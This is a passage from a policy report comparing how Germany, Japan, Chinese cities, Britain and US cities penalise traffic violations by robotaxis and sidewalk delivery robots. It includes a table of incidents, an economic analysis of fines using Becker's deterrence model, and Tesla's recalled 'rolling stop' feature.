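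No driverless passenger service had yet tested this arrangement in London. Uber and Wayve's cars still have drivers, so a bus-lane notice for one of them would not test it.

### Germany's keeper, manufacturer and technical supervisor

Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved operating areas since 2021. The law divides responsibility among three parties. The keeper, who runs the vehicle and is normally its registered holder, must maintain it and ensure that someone supervises it. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle can follow traffic rules by itself and that its electronics are secure. The technical supervisor is a person, similar to a remote assistant, who can switch off the driving system or approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes.

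In *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, Kleemann and Arzt (2021) point out that the German law is addressed mainly to keepers rather than drivers, and that a private person could hardly carry out a keeper's duties. The government seems to have expected this, since it assumed in its bill, published by the German parliament, that private citizens would not be keepers of these vehicles in the foreseeable future. It estimated that the law would cost businesses about €10.8 million a year.

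It is hard to say who would be fined if an empty car ran a red light in Germany. Police normally fine the driver, who must have been at fault. The parties responsible for a driverless car each have their own duties, so a fine would probably have to be based on a breach of one of those duties. A keeper who skipped required maintenance could be at fault, and so could a supervisor who approved an illegal manoeuvre. German law also allows authorities to fine a company when one of its managers has breached a duty that applies to the company.

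If the keeper and supervisor had done everything correctly and the software misread the traffic light, the manufacturer would be the best candidate for a fine. But one mistake does not prove that the manufacturer broke its duties, just as one Waymo violation does not prove a safety defect under US law. The authorities might do better to examine the vehicle's approval than to look for someone to fine. Parking violations are easier to handle because German law already lets authorities charge the keeper for the cost of the case when they cannot identify the driver.

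According to a 2026 paper by the Bundestag's research service, the keeper is liable for compensation after a crash even if not at fault, so a victim does not have to work out which of the three parties made the mistake. Traffic fines have no equally simple rule, which is surprising given how carefully the law defines the parties' duties.

Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from Germany's digital industry association, objects to Germany's requirements for a full inspection of each vehicle every 90 days and a test drive as part of the checks before it goes out. Bitkom argues that the vehicles already diagnose their own faults continuously. Its members would save money if the rules changed, but the objection is reasonable for traffic violations. An inspection can find a dirty sensor or worn brakes, but it probably would not have found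 the fault that made Waymo's cars pass school buses, because those cars were running their new software as written.

German legislators anticipated the problem with police hand signals that led to one of Waymo's November 2026 recalls. In March 2021, the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, asked for the law to cover police officers' signals and instructions, according to the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021).

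No German fine or suspension over a driverless car's traffic violation seems to be on public record.

### Japan's instructions to permit holders

In Japan, a company needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the local police, to run vehicles without a driver. The permit system began in April 2023. An official outline, *特定自動運行に係る許可制度の創設について*, explains that the company must submit a plan for how it will operate and what it will do when the driving system cannot handle a situation. The commission can then enforce the permit against the company after a violation, without having to find a driver.

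The commission usually responds to a violation with a written instruction. Under Osaka Prefectural Police's criteria, *特定自動運行実施者への指示の基準*, it should issue one after any violation of traffic law unless there is clearly no need. The instruction must be proportionate, relate to the violation and not place an excessive burden on the company. Each violation leads to one instruction.

The commission's orders depend on whether the problem is still going on. If a driverless bus had stopped illegally and was still there, the commission would tell the company to move it. If a problem needed immediate correction and the company could not correct it, the commission would order the company to stop operating until the problem was fixed. The commission should also require whatever is needed to prevent similar violations, and it can make the company report what it has done. California's notice of noncompliance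 includes none of these orders.

The commission can suspend or revoke the permit, normally after the company disobeys an instruction. The Kumamoto Prefectural Public Safety Commission's *特定自動運行の許可の取消し、許可の効力の停止の基準* (2023) lists several cases in which the commission can act immediately, including when a company repeatedly commits serious violations within a short time, ignores warnings, or follows an instruction but then commits the same kind of violation again.

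Waymo's freeway problem resembles this second case, because its cars entered closed lanes again after the June 2026 update. If a Japanese commission had issued an instruction in the spring, it could have suspended the permit in the autumn without proving that Waymo had disobeyed. The company therefore bears the risk that its repair is inadequate. This could be harsh on a company that made an honest effort, although the commission can choose a lighter response.

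Osaka Prefectural Police's *特定自動運行の許可の取消し、許可の効力の停止の基準* also grades violations by severity, and a sufficiently high grade allows immediate suspension or revocation of a company's permit. This is a little like the points system for human drivers, and it gives companies a better idea of what to expect than California's undefined "unreasonable risk" standard.

The police do much of the administrative work. Kagoshima Prefectural Police's *特定自動運行に係る行政処分等に関する事務処理要領について* (2023) sets out how officers should handle instructions, suspensions and revocations, and Kumamoto's criteria list the police headquarters as the contact. The commission still makes the formal decision. An officer's report can therefore lead to action against the permit without going through a separate transport regulator.

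The criteria contain no scale of fines for violations by the vehicles. Some breaches of the traffic law carry criminal penalties, and once police have referred such a case for prosecution, Kumamoto's commission can suspend a permit without first issuing an instruction. But a company that corrected each minor violation when told to could apparently keep its permit without paying a fine.

There appears to be no public record of a commission suspending one of these permits. The official outline describes services in limited areas, such as transport for older people in the countryside and vehicles on former railway lines. These would have far fewer opportunities to break traffic rules than thousands of robotaxis in California, so the lack of recorded suspensions does not necessarily mean that the system works well or that the police are lenient.

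### China's city rules

China has left much of its regulation of autonomous vehicles to its cities. Yu, Zhu and Zheng (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Regulation in Beijing*, argue that it was too early for national legislation and that local rules could build on the existing framework.

Shenzhen adopted its regulations on intelligent connected vehicles in June 2022, and the Shenzhen Justice Bureau's *深圳经济特区智能网联汽车管理条例* (2024) provides an English translation. When a car breaks a traffic rule, the traffic police deal with the driver if there is one, or with the owner or manager if the car is fully autonomous and has no driver. Including the manager helps when a finance company owns the cars, because police can go to the company that runs them. This makes the rule more flexible than North Carolina's, but the penalty may still not reach whoever wrote the software.

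Beijing's legislature passed its regulation later, on 31 December 2024, and it took effect on 1 April 2025, according to the China Justice Observer's *Beijing Passes Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2025). The Beijing Municipal Government's *北京市自动驾驶汽车条例（征求意见稿）*, a draft for consultation, confined the cars to areas and roads chosen by the city and required the departments responsible for industry, transport and traffic policing to work together. Shenzhen's rule identifies the party that police should pursue after a violation. Under the Beijing draft, the city could also control a fleet by removing some of the roads it had chosen.

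In China, the *智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点实施指南（试行）*, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued with three other ministries, sets separate requirements for manufacturers of intelligent connected vehicles and for the organisations that use them in official pilots. It also has a section on suspending pilots and removing participants.

A proposed revision of China's national traffic law, *中华人民共和国道路交通安全法(修订草案)*, would make companies responsible for managing the safety of their own vehicles. According to the unofficial *Guide to Provisions Relevant to Automated Driving*, the draft includes a three-page chapter on automated driving. If legislators enact the draft, rules may become more similar across the country's cities.

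### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) puts the number at about 80 to 100, and the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu says at least 100. Some were on major ring roads, and one passenger was reportedly stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. Several vehicles rear-ended others, but police reported no injuries.

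According to the first article, the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and stopped where they were, which the software treated as the safest option. Waymo's cars had caused similar trouble during San Francisco's power cut three months earlier. In both cities, a rule that made sense for one car with a problem blocked traffic when many cars followed it at the same time.

The next day Apollo Go confirmed that it had stopped taking bookings throughout Wuhan. On 2 April the city's transport bureau said it was investigating the cause and pressing the company to correct the problem, and that it would publish the results. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that cars began to return in early August, after about four months, but only in outer districts with simpler traffic. Customers in one of those districts struggled to get a ride.

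The halt in Wuhan interrupted service in Apollo Go's largest fully driverless area in China, which covered about 3,000 square kilometres. It is unclear whether the city formally ordered the halt or the company stopped under pressure. Neither account mentions a fine. FintecDaily reports that by early September Apollo Go still had not disclosed exactly what had failed or how it had repaired the system. A published order like the one California issued to Waymo would have shown who made the decision and what the company had to do before resuming service.

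After Baidu's stoppage in Wuhan, China stopped issuing robotaxi authorisations for several months and resumed in July, San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*. Momenta, another Chinese developer, then received a licence to test in Shenzhen, according to Tessier (2026) in *Robotaxis en Chine*. The freeze gave the authorities time to consider whether other fleets had the same weakness, but it also delayed companies whose cars had not caused the stoppage. Such a freeze gives a company little reason to be more careful than its competitors, because the company would be delayed either way.

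Chinese officials also finished preparing a mandatory national safety standard on 16 June, ready for approval. It would require a driving system to handle a lost connection without relying on remote assistance. This would address the reported cause in Wuhan more directly than a fine, and it would apply to every company. The standard would still need to define a reasonable response, because the engineers who programmed the system to stop in a traffic lane presumably considered that reasonable.

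### Legal powers and recorded enforcement

The Wuhan case involved a breakdown, which the authorities did not publicly treat as a series of traffic offences. It is evidence that Chinese cities can keep a fleet off the road, but not that they regularly punish companies for illegal turns or parking. Traffic police in Shenzhen may have dealt with many such violations, since ordinary tickets rarely make the news.

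Britain has the widest range of sanctions available but the least experience of using them. Baidu's Apollo Go may add to that experience. It began testing in London with Uber and the taxi app Freenow in July 2026 and plans to open to the public in 2027. Its first year of public service could begin under the pilot rules and end under the full Act.

The table is current as of late 2026. The last column covers only action against driverless services, not penalties for cars with a driver on board.

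| Place and rule | Who answers | Sanction | Who imposes it | Enforcement on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, full Act, due in late 2027 | Self-driving entity, and the licensed operator for its own duties | Compliance notice, redress notice, fine, or suspension of the authorisation | Secretary of State | None, as it is not in force |
| Britain, passenger pilots since May 2026 | Permit holder | Compliance notice, or a change to, suspension of or withdrawal of the permit | DVSA, for the Secretary of State | None known |
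| London, parking and bus lanes | Vehicle's owner | Penalty charge | Borough or TfL | None known |
| Germany, since 2021 | Keeper, manufacturer and technical supervisor, each for their own duties | Probably a fine for a breach of duty, or action on the vehicle's approval | Federal and state authorities | None known |
| Japan, since 2023 | Permit holder | Instruction, then suspension or revocation | Prefectural public safety commission | None known |
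| Shenzhen, since 2022 | Owner or manager, if there is no driver | Ordinary traffic penalty | Traffic police | No published cases known |
| Wuhan, 2026 | Apollo Go | Service halted for about four months, with no fine reported | Unclear whether the city ordered it | Yes, after a system failure |

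## Delivery robots on sidewalks

Britain can issue bus-lane penalties for driverless cars, and Shenzhen can ticket them, because the cars are registered. A delivery robot usually has no number plate and no owner on a public register, so a city cannot hold its owner liable as it does with parked robotaxis. Traffic police also do not normally patrol sidewalks. If a robot blocks someone's way, that person may not know where to complain unless the company has marked the robot.

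The Miami Herald's *Los Angeles neighborhoods see influx of 500 delivery bots* reports that Serve Robotics, which came out of Uber's Postmates delivery business, has more than 500 delivery robots in 40 Los Angeles neighbourhoods, up from two neighbourhoods in 2023. Coco Robotics runs a similar service. The two companies had about 100 robots in Chicago in March 2026, according to Hoodline's *1st ward alderman slams brakes on sidewalk robots after neighborhood revolt* (2026).

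### Rules written for pedestrians

Florida law gives a robot on a sidewalk "all the rights and duties applicable to a pedestrian", according to Miami-Dade County's proposed *Ordinance relating to the operation of personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (2026), which recites the state statute. The robot must also yield to pedestrians and not unreasonably interfere with them. The statute requires at least $100,000 in liability insurance and a marker on the robot with a unique number and the operator's name and contact details. Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* (2021) describes other states that have given robots the same status.

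Where delivery robots count as pedestrians, companies know how their robots should behave, but that status does not determine who pays when a robot crosses against the signal. Florida's law on driverless cars leaves a similar question open.

South Korea amended its Road Traffic Act in 2023 to count certified outdoor robots as pedestrians. A robot's operator must control it accurately and avoid endangering others. If the robot crosses a road unlawfully, the operator faces the same penalty as a pedestrian, at most 200,000 won (less than $200). The act defines an operator to include anyone who controls or manages the robot, so police could apparently fine an employee instead of the company.

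In Japan, the prefectural public safety commissions that issue permits for driverless vehicles also oversee sidewalk robots. Since April 2023, a company has had to notify the commission before using a remotely operated robot, but it does not need a permit. The robot may travel at up to 6 kilometres per hour and must follow the rules for pedestrians. The commission can instruct the company to correct a violation.

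### What Florida leaves to its cities

Florida allows delivery robots on sidewalks statewide but lets cities and counties add safety rules. A city cannot ban the robots or decide how many may operate, according to a Miami Herald report on Coral Gables. In June 2026, Coral Gables became the second city in Miami-Dade County to restrict them.

Miami Beach's ordinance, described in Miami Today's *Miami Beach puts delivery robots on shorter leash* (2026), limits delivery robots to 8 miles per hour. Each robot must have a safety flag and lights or reflectors, and must make a sound periodically. A robot may not stand on a sidewalk for more than 30 minutes unless it is making or collecting a delivery. The operator must give the city a 24-hour contact number and buy an annual permit for each robot. Commissioner Tanya Katzoff Bhatt, who sponsored the ordinance, called it "making the best of an unfortunate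 situation", since the city could not keep the robots off sidewalks laid out a century ago.

Miami-Dade's proposal covered the whole county, though cities could still adopt their own rules. It would have cut the idling limit to 10 minutes and required robots to display a number, plus a phone number or a scannable code linking to the operator's contact details. Fines for most violations would have been $250 for the first and $500 for each one after that, with each day counting as a separate offence. The county could also have limited the number of robots under each permit, as long as the limit did not effectively prohibit them. That clause might have tested Coral Gables' view that local governments cannot limit the number of robots.

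Commissioners were due to take a final vote on 17 November, according to Hits 97.3's *Miami-Dade Delivery Robots Could Soon Face New Speed Limits and Fines!* (2026). Miami Today's *Cost barriers bury food delivery robot regulations* (2026) reports that the plan stalled because running it would have cost more than its fees would bring in, which the county's code does not allow.

Low fees are an obstacle to enforcement. Miami Beach charges $100 a year per robot, so a fleet of 100 brings in $10,000, less than one inspector's salary.

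### City permits in San Francisco and Los Angeles

San Francisco's supervisors took a much stricter approach in December 2017. San Francisco Public Works' *Autonomous Delivery Devices* explains that the city allows robots on sidewalks only for testing, with three per permit and nine citywide. A permit lasts up to 180 days, with at most two 90-day extensions. Smart Cities Dive reported that the original rules also limited the robots to 3 miles per hour and to areas with few pedestrians, and required a human operator within 30 feet.

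An operator standing close to a robot can move it out of the way, and anyone it obstructs can see whom to complain to. This solves most of the problem of identifying who is responsible, but having an operator nearby also removes most of the commercial reason for using a robot.

San Francisco's public works director can modify, suspend or revoke a permit, and the company can appeal to the Board of Supervisors, according to the city. The board's 2019 ordinance, *Administrative, Public Works, Police Codes*, added administrative, civil and criminal penalties for unlawfully obstructing the public right-of-way, which includes running a device without a required permit.

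Los Angeles expects companies to run real delivery services. Under LADOT's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules and Guidelines* (2021), a robot may weigh up to 100 pounds and travel at 5 miles per hour on sidewalks. Each company can base up to 75 robots in each of three neighbourhood council areas, and can add three areas that score low on the city's equity index. If the limit of 75 applies there too, each company's maximum is 450. Serve's 500 robots may still comply, because LADOT can approve more and some of the robots may be based outside the city.

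A company with more than 50 robots pays a flat fee of $20,000 a year, which works out to $40 per robot for a fleet of 500. It must also post a bond of $100 per robot, which the city can use to pay for removing and storing the robots.

In Los Angeles, the department can suspend or revoke a permit, reduce the fleet or refuse to let it grow, but the rules contain no scale of fines. Most of the city's penalties are too heavy for a single minor violation, and California has the same problem with robotaxis.

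### What followed the incidents

News reports from 2025 and 2026 describe several incidents in which robots hit people, blocked them or damaged property. No city or state appears to have publicly cited, fined or suspended a company over any of them.

| Date and place | What happened | Rules that could have applied | Official action known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2025, West Hollywood | A Serve robot and a mobility scooter collided | City permit | None |
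| 17 September 2025, Los Angeles | A Serve robot reportedly blocked a fire engine for a short time | City permit | None |
| Reported in 2025, Chicago | A pedestrian needed stitches after colliding with a robot | City permit, which requires companies to report injuries | None |
| 15 January 2026, Miami | A train destroyed a stranded Coco robot | State law, as the city had no rules of its own | A congressman asked federal investigators for information |
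| March 2026, Chicago | Serve and Coco robots each broke a bus shelter | City permit | None |
| 31 August 2026, Chicago | Several Coco robots clogged a sidewalk | City permit | None |

The rider in West Hollywood was Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy. *A delivery robot's crash with a disabled man sparks controversy* (Harter, 2025) reports that Chaney was filming the robot as it repeatedly swerved into his scooter's path and then braked suddenly. Some people online accused him of staging the collision for a lawsuit, and he received death threats, according to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025). Serve said it regretted the times its robots got in people's way and promised to improve their navigation. That statement comes from the entertainment site Soap Central, which is also the source for the fire engine incident, so that incident is less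 certain.

In Chicago, Anthony Jonas turned a corner, stumbled over a robot and hit his eyelid on its visibility flag, according to CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*. Miami Beach requires robots to carry a similar flag for safety. Jonas was seeking legal action, so a court might award him compensation before the city imposes any penalty.

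The companies dealt with the broken bus shelters themselves. Coco accepted "full responsibility for the cost of repair", according to Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents*. Serve's chief executive said in GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* that the company had changed its software so that its robots slow down near shelters. A robot's depth sensors have trouble detecting glass, though sound waves bounce off it. Slowing down should help near known shelters, but it might not help near glass that the robot has no record of.

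Coco apologised for the inconvenience and blamed the August blockage on a deployment error that made several robots reroute simultaneously as they left their station (ABC7 San Francisco, *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'*, 2026). As with Waymo's cars at closed freeway lanes, one mistake affected several machines at once.

A witness said in FOX 26 Houston's *Caught on camera* (2026) that the Miami robot had been on the tracks for about 15 minutes before the train hit it. Coco said in NDTV's *Food Delivery Robot Stuck On Tracks Demolished By Train In Miami* that the cause was a rare hardware failure. Representative Jimmy Patronis (2026) wrote to the NTSB that a similar collision could be "far more severe". Miami-Dade's later proposal would have given a company six hours to remove a broken robot, and Los Angeles allows two hours, so neither deadline would have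 required Coco to clear the tracks before the train arrived.

In *Serve delivery robot reports (Los Angeles Police Department)*, Koebler (2023) asked the police for their records on Serve. The request cited a news report of a food delivery robot driving under police tape and through an active crime scene.

Alderman Daniel La Spata refused to let Serve and Coco expand in Chicago's 1st Ward after 83.7 per cent of residents who answered a survey strongly disagreed with the plan, WBEZ reports. This was the city's most restrictive response, and it was not a penalty for a particular incident. Popular Science calls the refusal a temporary ban on operating in the ward, but Hoodline's more detailed account says existing service could continue. At the end of the year, Serve still expanded to parts of the South Side with more than 48,000 residents (CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot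 service to Chicago's South Side* (2026)).

### Why penalties are rare

Violations do not seem rare enough to explain the lack of penalties. The organiser of the Chicago petition received complaints from 30 zip codes, most often about robots stopping in the middle of a sidewalk or crosswalk. Chicago has since created a category for robot complaints in 311, its system for reporting non-emergency problems. However, people who respond to a petition are not a representative sample, and the number of complaints per delivery is unknown.

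Officials probably never see most violations. The companies have to report injuries to Chicago, but this requirement doesn't cover a wheelchair user who has to turn back without being hurt. The best evidence is often the company's own video, since every Coco robot has five cameras that run constantly. Serve and Coco say they review the video when someone reports a safety issue, so whether it gets reviewed depends largely on a member of the public making a report.

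Some places had no rule to enforce. Officials in Glendale, next to Los Angeles, said the city had no ordinance or safety standard for the robots and nothing prohibiting them, according to Restaurant Business. Serve's robots had by then made more than 17,000 deliveries there (CBS News' *Glendale sees robot delivery fleet boom*). The council later decided against an immediate moratorium and chose to develop a pilot programme (Crescenta Valley Weekly's *Council Votes to Implement PDD Pilot Program*).

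Los Angeles had rules but had not assessed how well they were being enforced. A week after the West Hollywood collision, council member Eunisses Hernandez (2025) wrote in a motion that the city had not reassessed the programme since adopting it, and asked the transport department to analyse who was responsible for enforcement. The department had not yet reported when LAist's *Delivery bots* covered the issue in 2026.

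### Ten minutes on a kerb ramp

If a delivery robot blocks a kerb ramp, the short slope between the sidewalk and the crosswalk, a wheelchair user may have to wait, find another ramp or go into the road. Los Angeles and Miami Beach both forbid robots from blocking these ramps, but a complaint would go through a different process in each city.

| Step | Los Angeles | Miami Beach |
|---|---|---|
| Making a complaint | Call or email the company, or file a 311 request, which the company must answer | Call the company or the city, which holds a 24-hour number for each operator |
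| Identifying the company | A number, phone number and email address on the robot, plus a sign in raised letters and Braille | The marker required by state law, and the city's permit records |
| Checking what happened | Location and trip data that the company sends to the city, and the company's video | The complainant's photographs and the company's records |
| Possible penalty | A smaller fleet, or suspension or loss of the permit | A fine, impoundment of the robot or suspension of the permit |

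Los Angeles classes a robot that has been still for an hour or less as "dwelling", and it bans dwelling on kerb ramps. A robot that stops on a kerb ramp for ten minutes therefore breaks the rules as soon as it stops. The company has two hours to correct a badly parked robot, but that period begins only when the city notifies the company, so the robot would have left long before the deadline.

Companies must report the route and duration of each delivery, so the city should be able to confirm the complaint from its data. The person who complained could not easily confirm it, because LADOT treats data on individual robots as confidential and withholds it from public records requests.

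One confirmed violation would probably have no further consequences. LADOT can revoke a permit if a company fails to meet the parking and dwelling standards "on a monthly basis", and a company that ignores 311 requests can lose part of its fleet. A company that answers the request, apologises and closes it has complied with the 311 rule.

Miami Beach can respond to a single violation more easily because it can impose a fine. A robot that blocked a ramp for ten minutes would violate the ordinance despite the 30-minute idling limit, because the ordinance separately bans blocking access to ramps. But the city gave companies a six-month grace period, so it would not have fined the company for this until about August 2026. Without a feed of location data, the city might also need a time-stamped photograph or the company's cooperation to prove how long the robot stood there.

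The county's draft would have specified a fine of $250 for a first offence. It would also have let a robot stop on the textured warning pad at the edge of the road when necessary to reach the crosswalk, an exception that a ban on stopping on ramps probably needs. An official would have to decide whether a robot that had stood there for ten minutes was still waiting to cross.

The phone number matters more than any of these penalties to the person who needs the ramp, because a remote operator may be able to move the robot at once. Los Angeles requires a 24-hour contact for emergency removals but sets no deadline for answering a pedestrian's call, whereas California gives robotaxi companies 30 seconds to answer an emergency official. According to the 2021 Axios article, the University of Pittsburgh paused its tests of Starship's robots after a student who uses a wheelchair tweeted that one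 had partly blocked a ramp. This is the only curb-ramp case in these reports with a prompt consequence, and it did not involve a city.

### Access, safety records and uniform rules

Disability advocates object to robots blocking sidewalks as well as to collisions. Chaney wants companies to include disabled people when they design the robots. Josh Robertson, who started the Chicago petition, said that users of wheelchairs, walkers and crutches had all described problems. Bhatt's complaint about Miami Beach is partly that some sidewalks may be too narrow for a wheelchair and a robot to pass each other, even when the robot operates as it should.

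After the bus shelter crash, Coco told Government Technology that it was the first time one of its robots had hit "a structure like this" in more than a million miles of deliveries. Coco and Serve Robotics both say their robots in Chicago go no faster than 5 miles per hour. Serve says its robots slow down around people, tend to take wide paths and reroute around congested sidewalks where possible, and that remote operators are ready to help. The companies also argue that the robots replace car trips, which could make streets safer.

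Coco's figure is good evidence that its robots rarely crash into structures, but it does not address the complaint about access, because a robot that never hits anything can still block many ramps. A better measure would be how many times per thousand deliveries a robot stops on a ramp or crosswalk for more than, say, a minute. Los Angeles may already receive enough location data to estimate this, and the companies certainly could.

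The case for uniform state rules is that a robot can easily cross a city boundary during a delivery. A robot built to Miami-Dade's proposed standards would still need a safety flag to enter Miami Beach. The speed limit would change too, and Coral Gables Magazine describes commissioners there debating limits of 6 to 8 miles per hour. Building a different robot for each city would be expensive for a small company.

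This argument is convincing for equipment, insurance and identification. A single state standard in these areas would also help pedestrians, who would know what to look for on any robot. The argument is weaker for speed limits and restricted areas. Miami-Dade's draft required geofencing, which adjusts a robot's behaviour to its location, so the same robot could slow down automatically at a city boundary. Sidewalk widths and crowds also vary from street to street, and a state legislature is unlikely to know which ramps a robot keeps blocking. Serve itself does not seem to need a single set of rules, since it told LAist that it pays permit fees in Los Angeles, Chicago and West Hollywood and is open to similar schemes in other cities.

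## Whether penalties change how a fleet behaves

A $115 parking ticket for a robotaxi, or a $250 fine for a delivery robot on a kerb ramp, gives a company a financial reason to change its machines only if paying costs more than preventing the violation. Economists have a standard way of checking this, which may suit fleets better than people because a company can do the calculation from its own records.

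### The expected cost of a violation

The economist Gary Becker set out the model in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which starts from the observation that societies do not take obedience for granted and spend money on catching offenders. A person who cares only about costs and benefits will keep a rule when

p × f > g

where p is the chance that the authorities detect the violation and impose the penalty, f is the size of the penalty, and g is what the person gains by breaking the rule. A $200 fine with a one-in-four chance of being caught costs $50 on average, so it deters anyone who would gain less than $50.

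The same reasoning gives the penalty that makes offenders bear the harm they cause. If h is the harm to other people, the penalty should be

f = h / p

because the offender then pays h on average. Suppose a robotaxi double-parks and delays a busload of people, who lose time worth $20 in total. If officers catch one such case in 20, the fine should be $400. A $20 fine would cost the company only $1 per violation on average.

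The formula assumes that the company cares only about the average cost. That is reasonable for parking tickets, but not for a suspension that could ruin the business.

Harm is also hard to measure. Passing a stopped school bus usually hurts nobody, so any estimate of harm has to include the small chance of killing a child. Public bodies bear some of the other costs. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society argues that first responders in San Francisco and Austin are "effectively subsidizing" the development and operation of automated vehicles.

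### A fleet that makes 20 million trips

Suppose a fleet makes 20 million trips a year and stops illegally once every 10,000 trips, or 2,000 times a year. Officers ticket 5 per cent of those stops, or 100, at $115 each, which is about the average for Waymo's parking tickets in San Francisco. The company pays $11,500 a year, or $5.75 per violation. By Becker's reasoning, that penalty is high enough only if the average illegal stop does no more than $5.75 of harm.

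Suppose that fixing the software would cost $500,000 in engineers' time and testing, and that each trip earns $20 in fares. Both figures are guesses, but the results differ so much that better figures would probably not change their order.

| Penalty | How it adds up | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Flat $115 fine, 5 per cent detected | 100 × $115 | $11,500 a year |
| Flat $115 fine, every violation detected | 2,000 × $115 | $230,000 a year |
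| Fine that rises by $115 each time, 5 per cent detected | $115 + $230 + … + $11,500 | $580,750 a year |
| Rising fine, every violation detected | $115 + $230 + … + $230,000 | About $230 million a year |
| Loss of the permit for one week | About 385,000 trips × $20 | About $7.7 million in fares |

With the flat fine, the company would need more than 43 years to recover the cost of the fix. The threat to its permit could still persuade it. If n is the number of violations that a fix would prevent in a year, q is the extra chance of losing the permit because of the fault, L is the cost of losing it, and C is the cost of the fix, then the fix pays for itself within the year when

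n × p × f + q × L > C

In this example, q would have to be a little over 6 per cent, or about one in 16. If the fix lasted five years, an extra risk of just over 1 per cent a year would be enough. A small chance of a one-week suspension can therefore be a much stronger reason to make the fix than a hundred tickets.

A fine that rises with each repeat would also make the fix worthwhile. If the first ticket cost $115 and each later one cost $115 more than the last, the hundredth would cost $11,500, as much as all hundred at the flat rate. The total would be $580,750, and the fix would pay for itself in the first year. Even a partial fix would be worthwhile, since halving the number of tickets would cut the total to $146,625.

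If the company had to hand over logs showing every violation, the flat fine would bring in $230,000 and the fix would pay for itself in just over two years. But if the rising fine applied to every violation, it would take more than half of the fleet's $400 million in annual fares for a mistake that happens once in 10,000 trips. A legislature that required such logs would therefore have to lower the fines. If an illegal stop does $50 of harm, the right fine is $1,000 when officers catch 5 per cent of stops and $50 when the logs show them all, and the company would pay $100,000 a year in either case.

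### How a fleet differs from a city full of drivers

Because every car in a fleet runs the same software, a fault tends to recur across the fleet, and one correction can fix it in every car. Until the software is corrected, the hypothetical fleet keeps making about 38 illegal stops a week, no matter how many fines the company has paid.

A company also knows its chance of being caught much better than a driver does. Most drivers can only guess how often police watch a particular junction. A robotaxi company can compare its tickets with its recordings and find out, for example, that only one violation in 20 leads to a ticket. Drivers who overestimate the risk may obey a rule that police rarely enforce, but a company that has measured the risk has less reason to obey it.

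A fine can affect how the cars drive only if a manager cares about the cost and gives engineers time to reduce it. In a large company, the people who decide where the cars stop could easily never see the fines if the accounts department pays one monthly invoice for the whole fleet. A company could deal with this by charging fines to the driving team's budget or by sending every ticket to an engineer as a fault report. A report with a time and place would be useful to the engineer even if there were no fine. Waymo told Gazetteer SF that it was learning from its cars' mistakes, which it might well do without being fined.

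Penalties also work differently on errors than on deliberate violations. When a car misreads a sign, the company gains nothing from the violation itself and saves only the cost of finding and correcting the fault, so it weighs the fine against that cost. When the company has programmed the car to break a rule, the correction may only require switching off a feature, but the company then loses whatever the feature was worth on every trip.

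An officer watching from the kerb could not tell whether some of the driving that Bindley described in San Francisco in late 2025 was intended by Waymo or a mistake. At a four-way stop, a Waymo set off alongside the car next to it to avoid waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. Setting off with the other car looks like the "confidently assertive" driving that Waymo wanted, while the missing signal is more likely a mistake. One resident had also heard from a friend about a Waymo that slowed at a junction without quite stopping. Waymo said it designs its cars to stop fully, so if the friend was right, that was also a mistake.

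### Tesla's rolling stops

The clearest case of a programmed violation is Tesla's "rolling stop" function, because the company described it in a federal recall filing. Tesla added the function in October 2020 to Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver-assistance system that a person in the driver's seat had to supervise. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the car could go through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour without stopping.

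It would do so only if the driver had enabled the function and the car was already below that speed. The car also needed a good view and had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and the speed limit on every road into the junction had to be 30 miles per hour or less. Otherwise it would stop completely.

These conditions are much like the San Francisco resident's defence that she rolls through stop signs only when it is safe. Her judgment leaves no written record, but Tesla had specified exactly when its cars would break the law, so nobody had to infer intent from the way a car moved.

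Tesla met NHTSA to discuss the function on 10 and 19 January 2022. On 20 January, 15 months after releasing it, the company decided to recall 53,822 cars and disable the function with a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the function. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said on Twitter that "there were no safety issues", according to Insurance Journal (2022).

Musk had a point, since the conditions for rolling through a stop were cautious and many human drivers do it with less care. But two of the conditions depended on the car detecting other people. If its cameras missed a cyclist, the software would treat the junction as empty and roll through when a full stop was most needed. A complete stop gives both the car and its driver another chance to notice someone they missed.

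The case also shows how a fine can go to the wrong party. If police had ticketed one of these cars, the driver would have paid, although Tesla had written the conditions, so for Tesla f was close to zero. The prospect of a federal defect case seems to have moved the company to act, which a thousand tickets to its customers might not have done. Tesla made its decision within ten days of regulators raising the matter.

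A year after that recall, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars because the same driving system could still behave unsafely around junctions and did not always follow speed limits. Fortune (2023) lists incomplete stops among the examples. These could have been a programmed choice or an error, and the remedy would depend on which.

### Faster settings and speeding robotaxis

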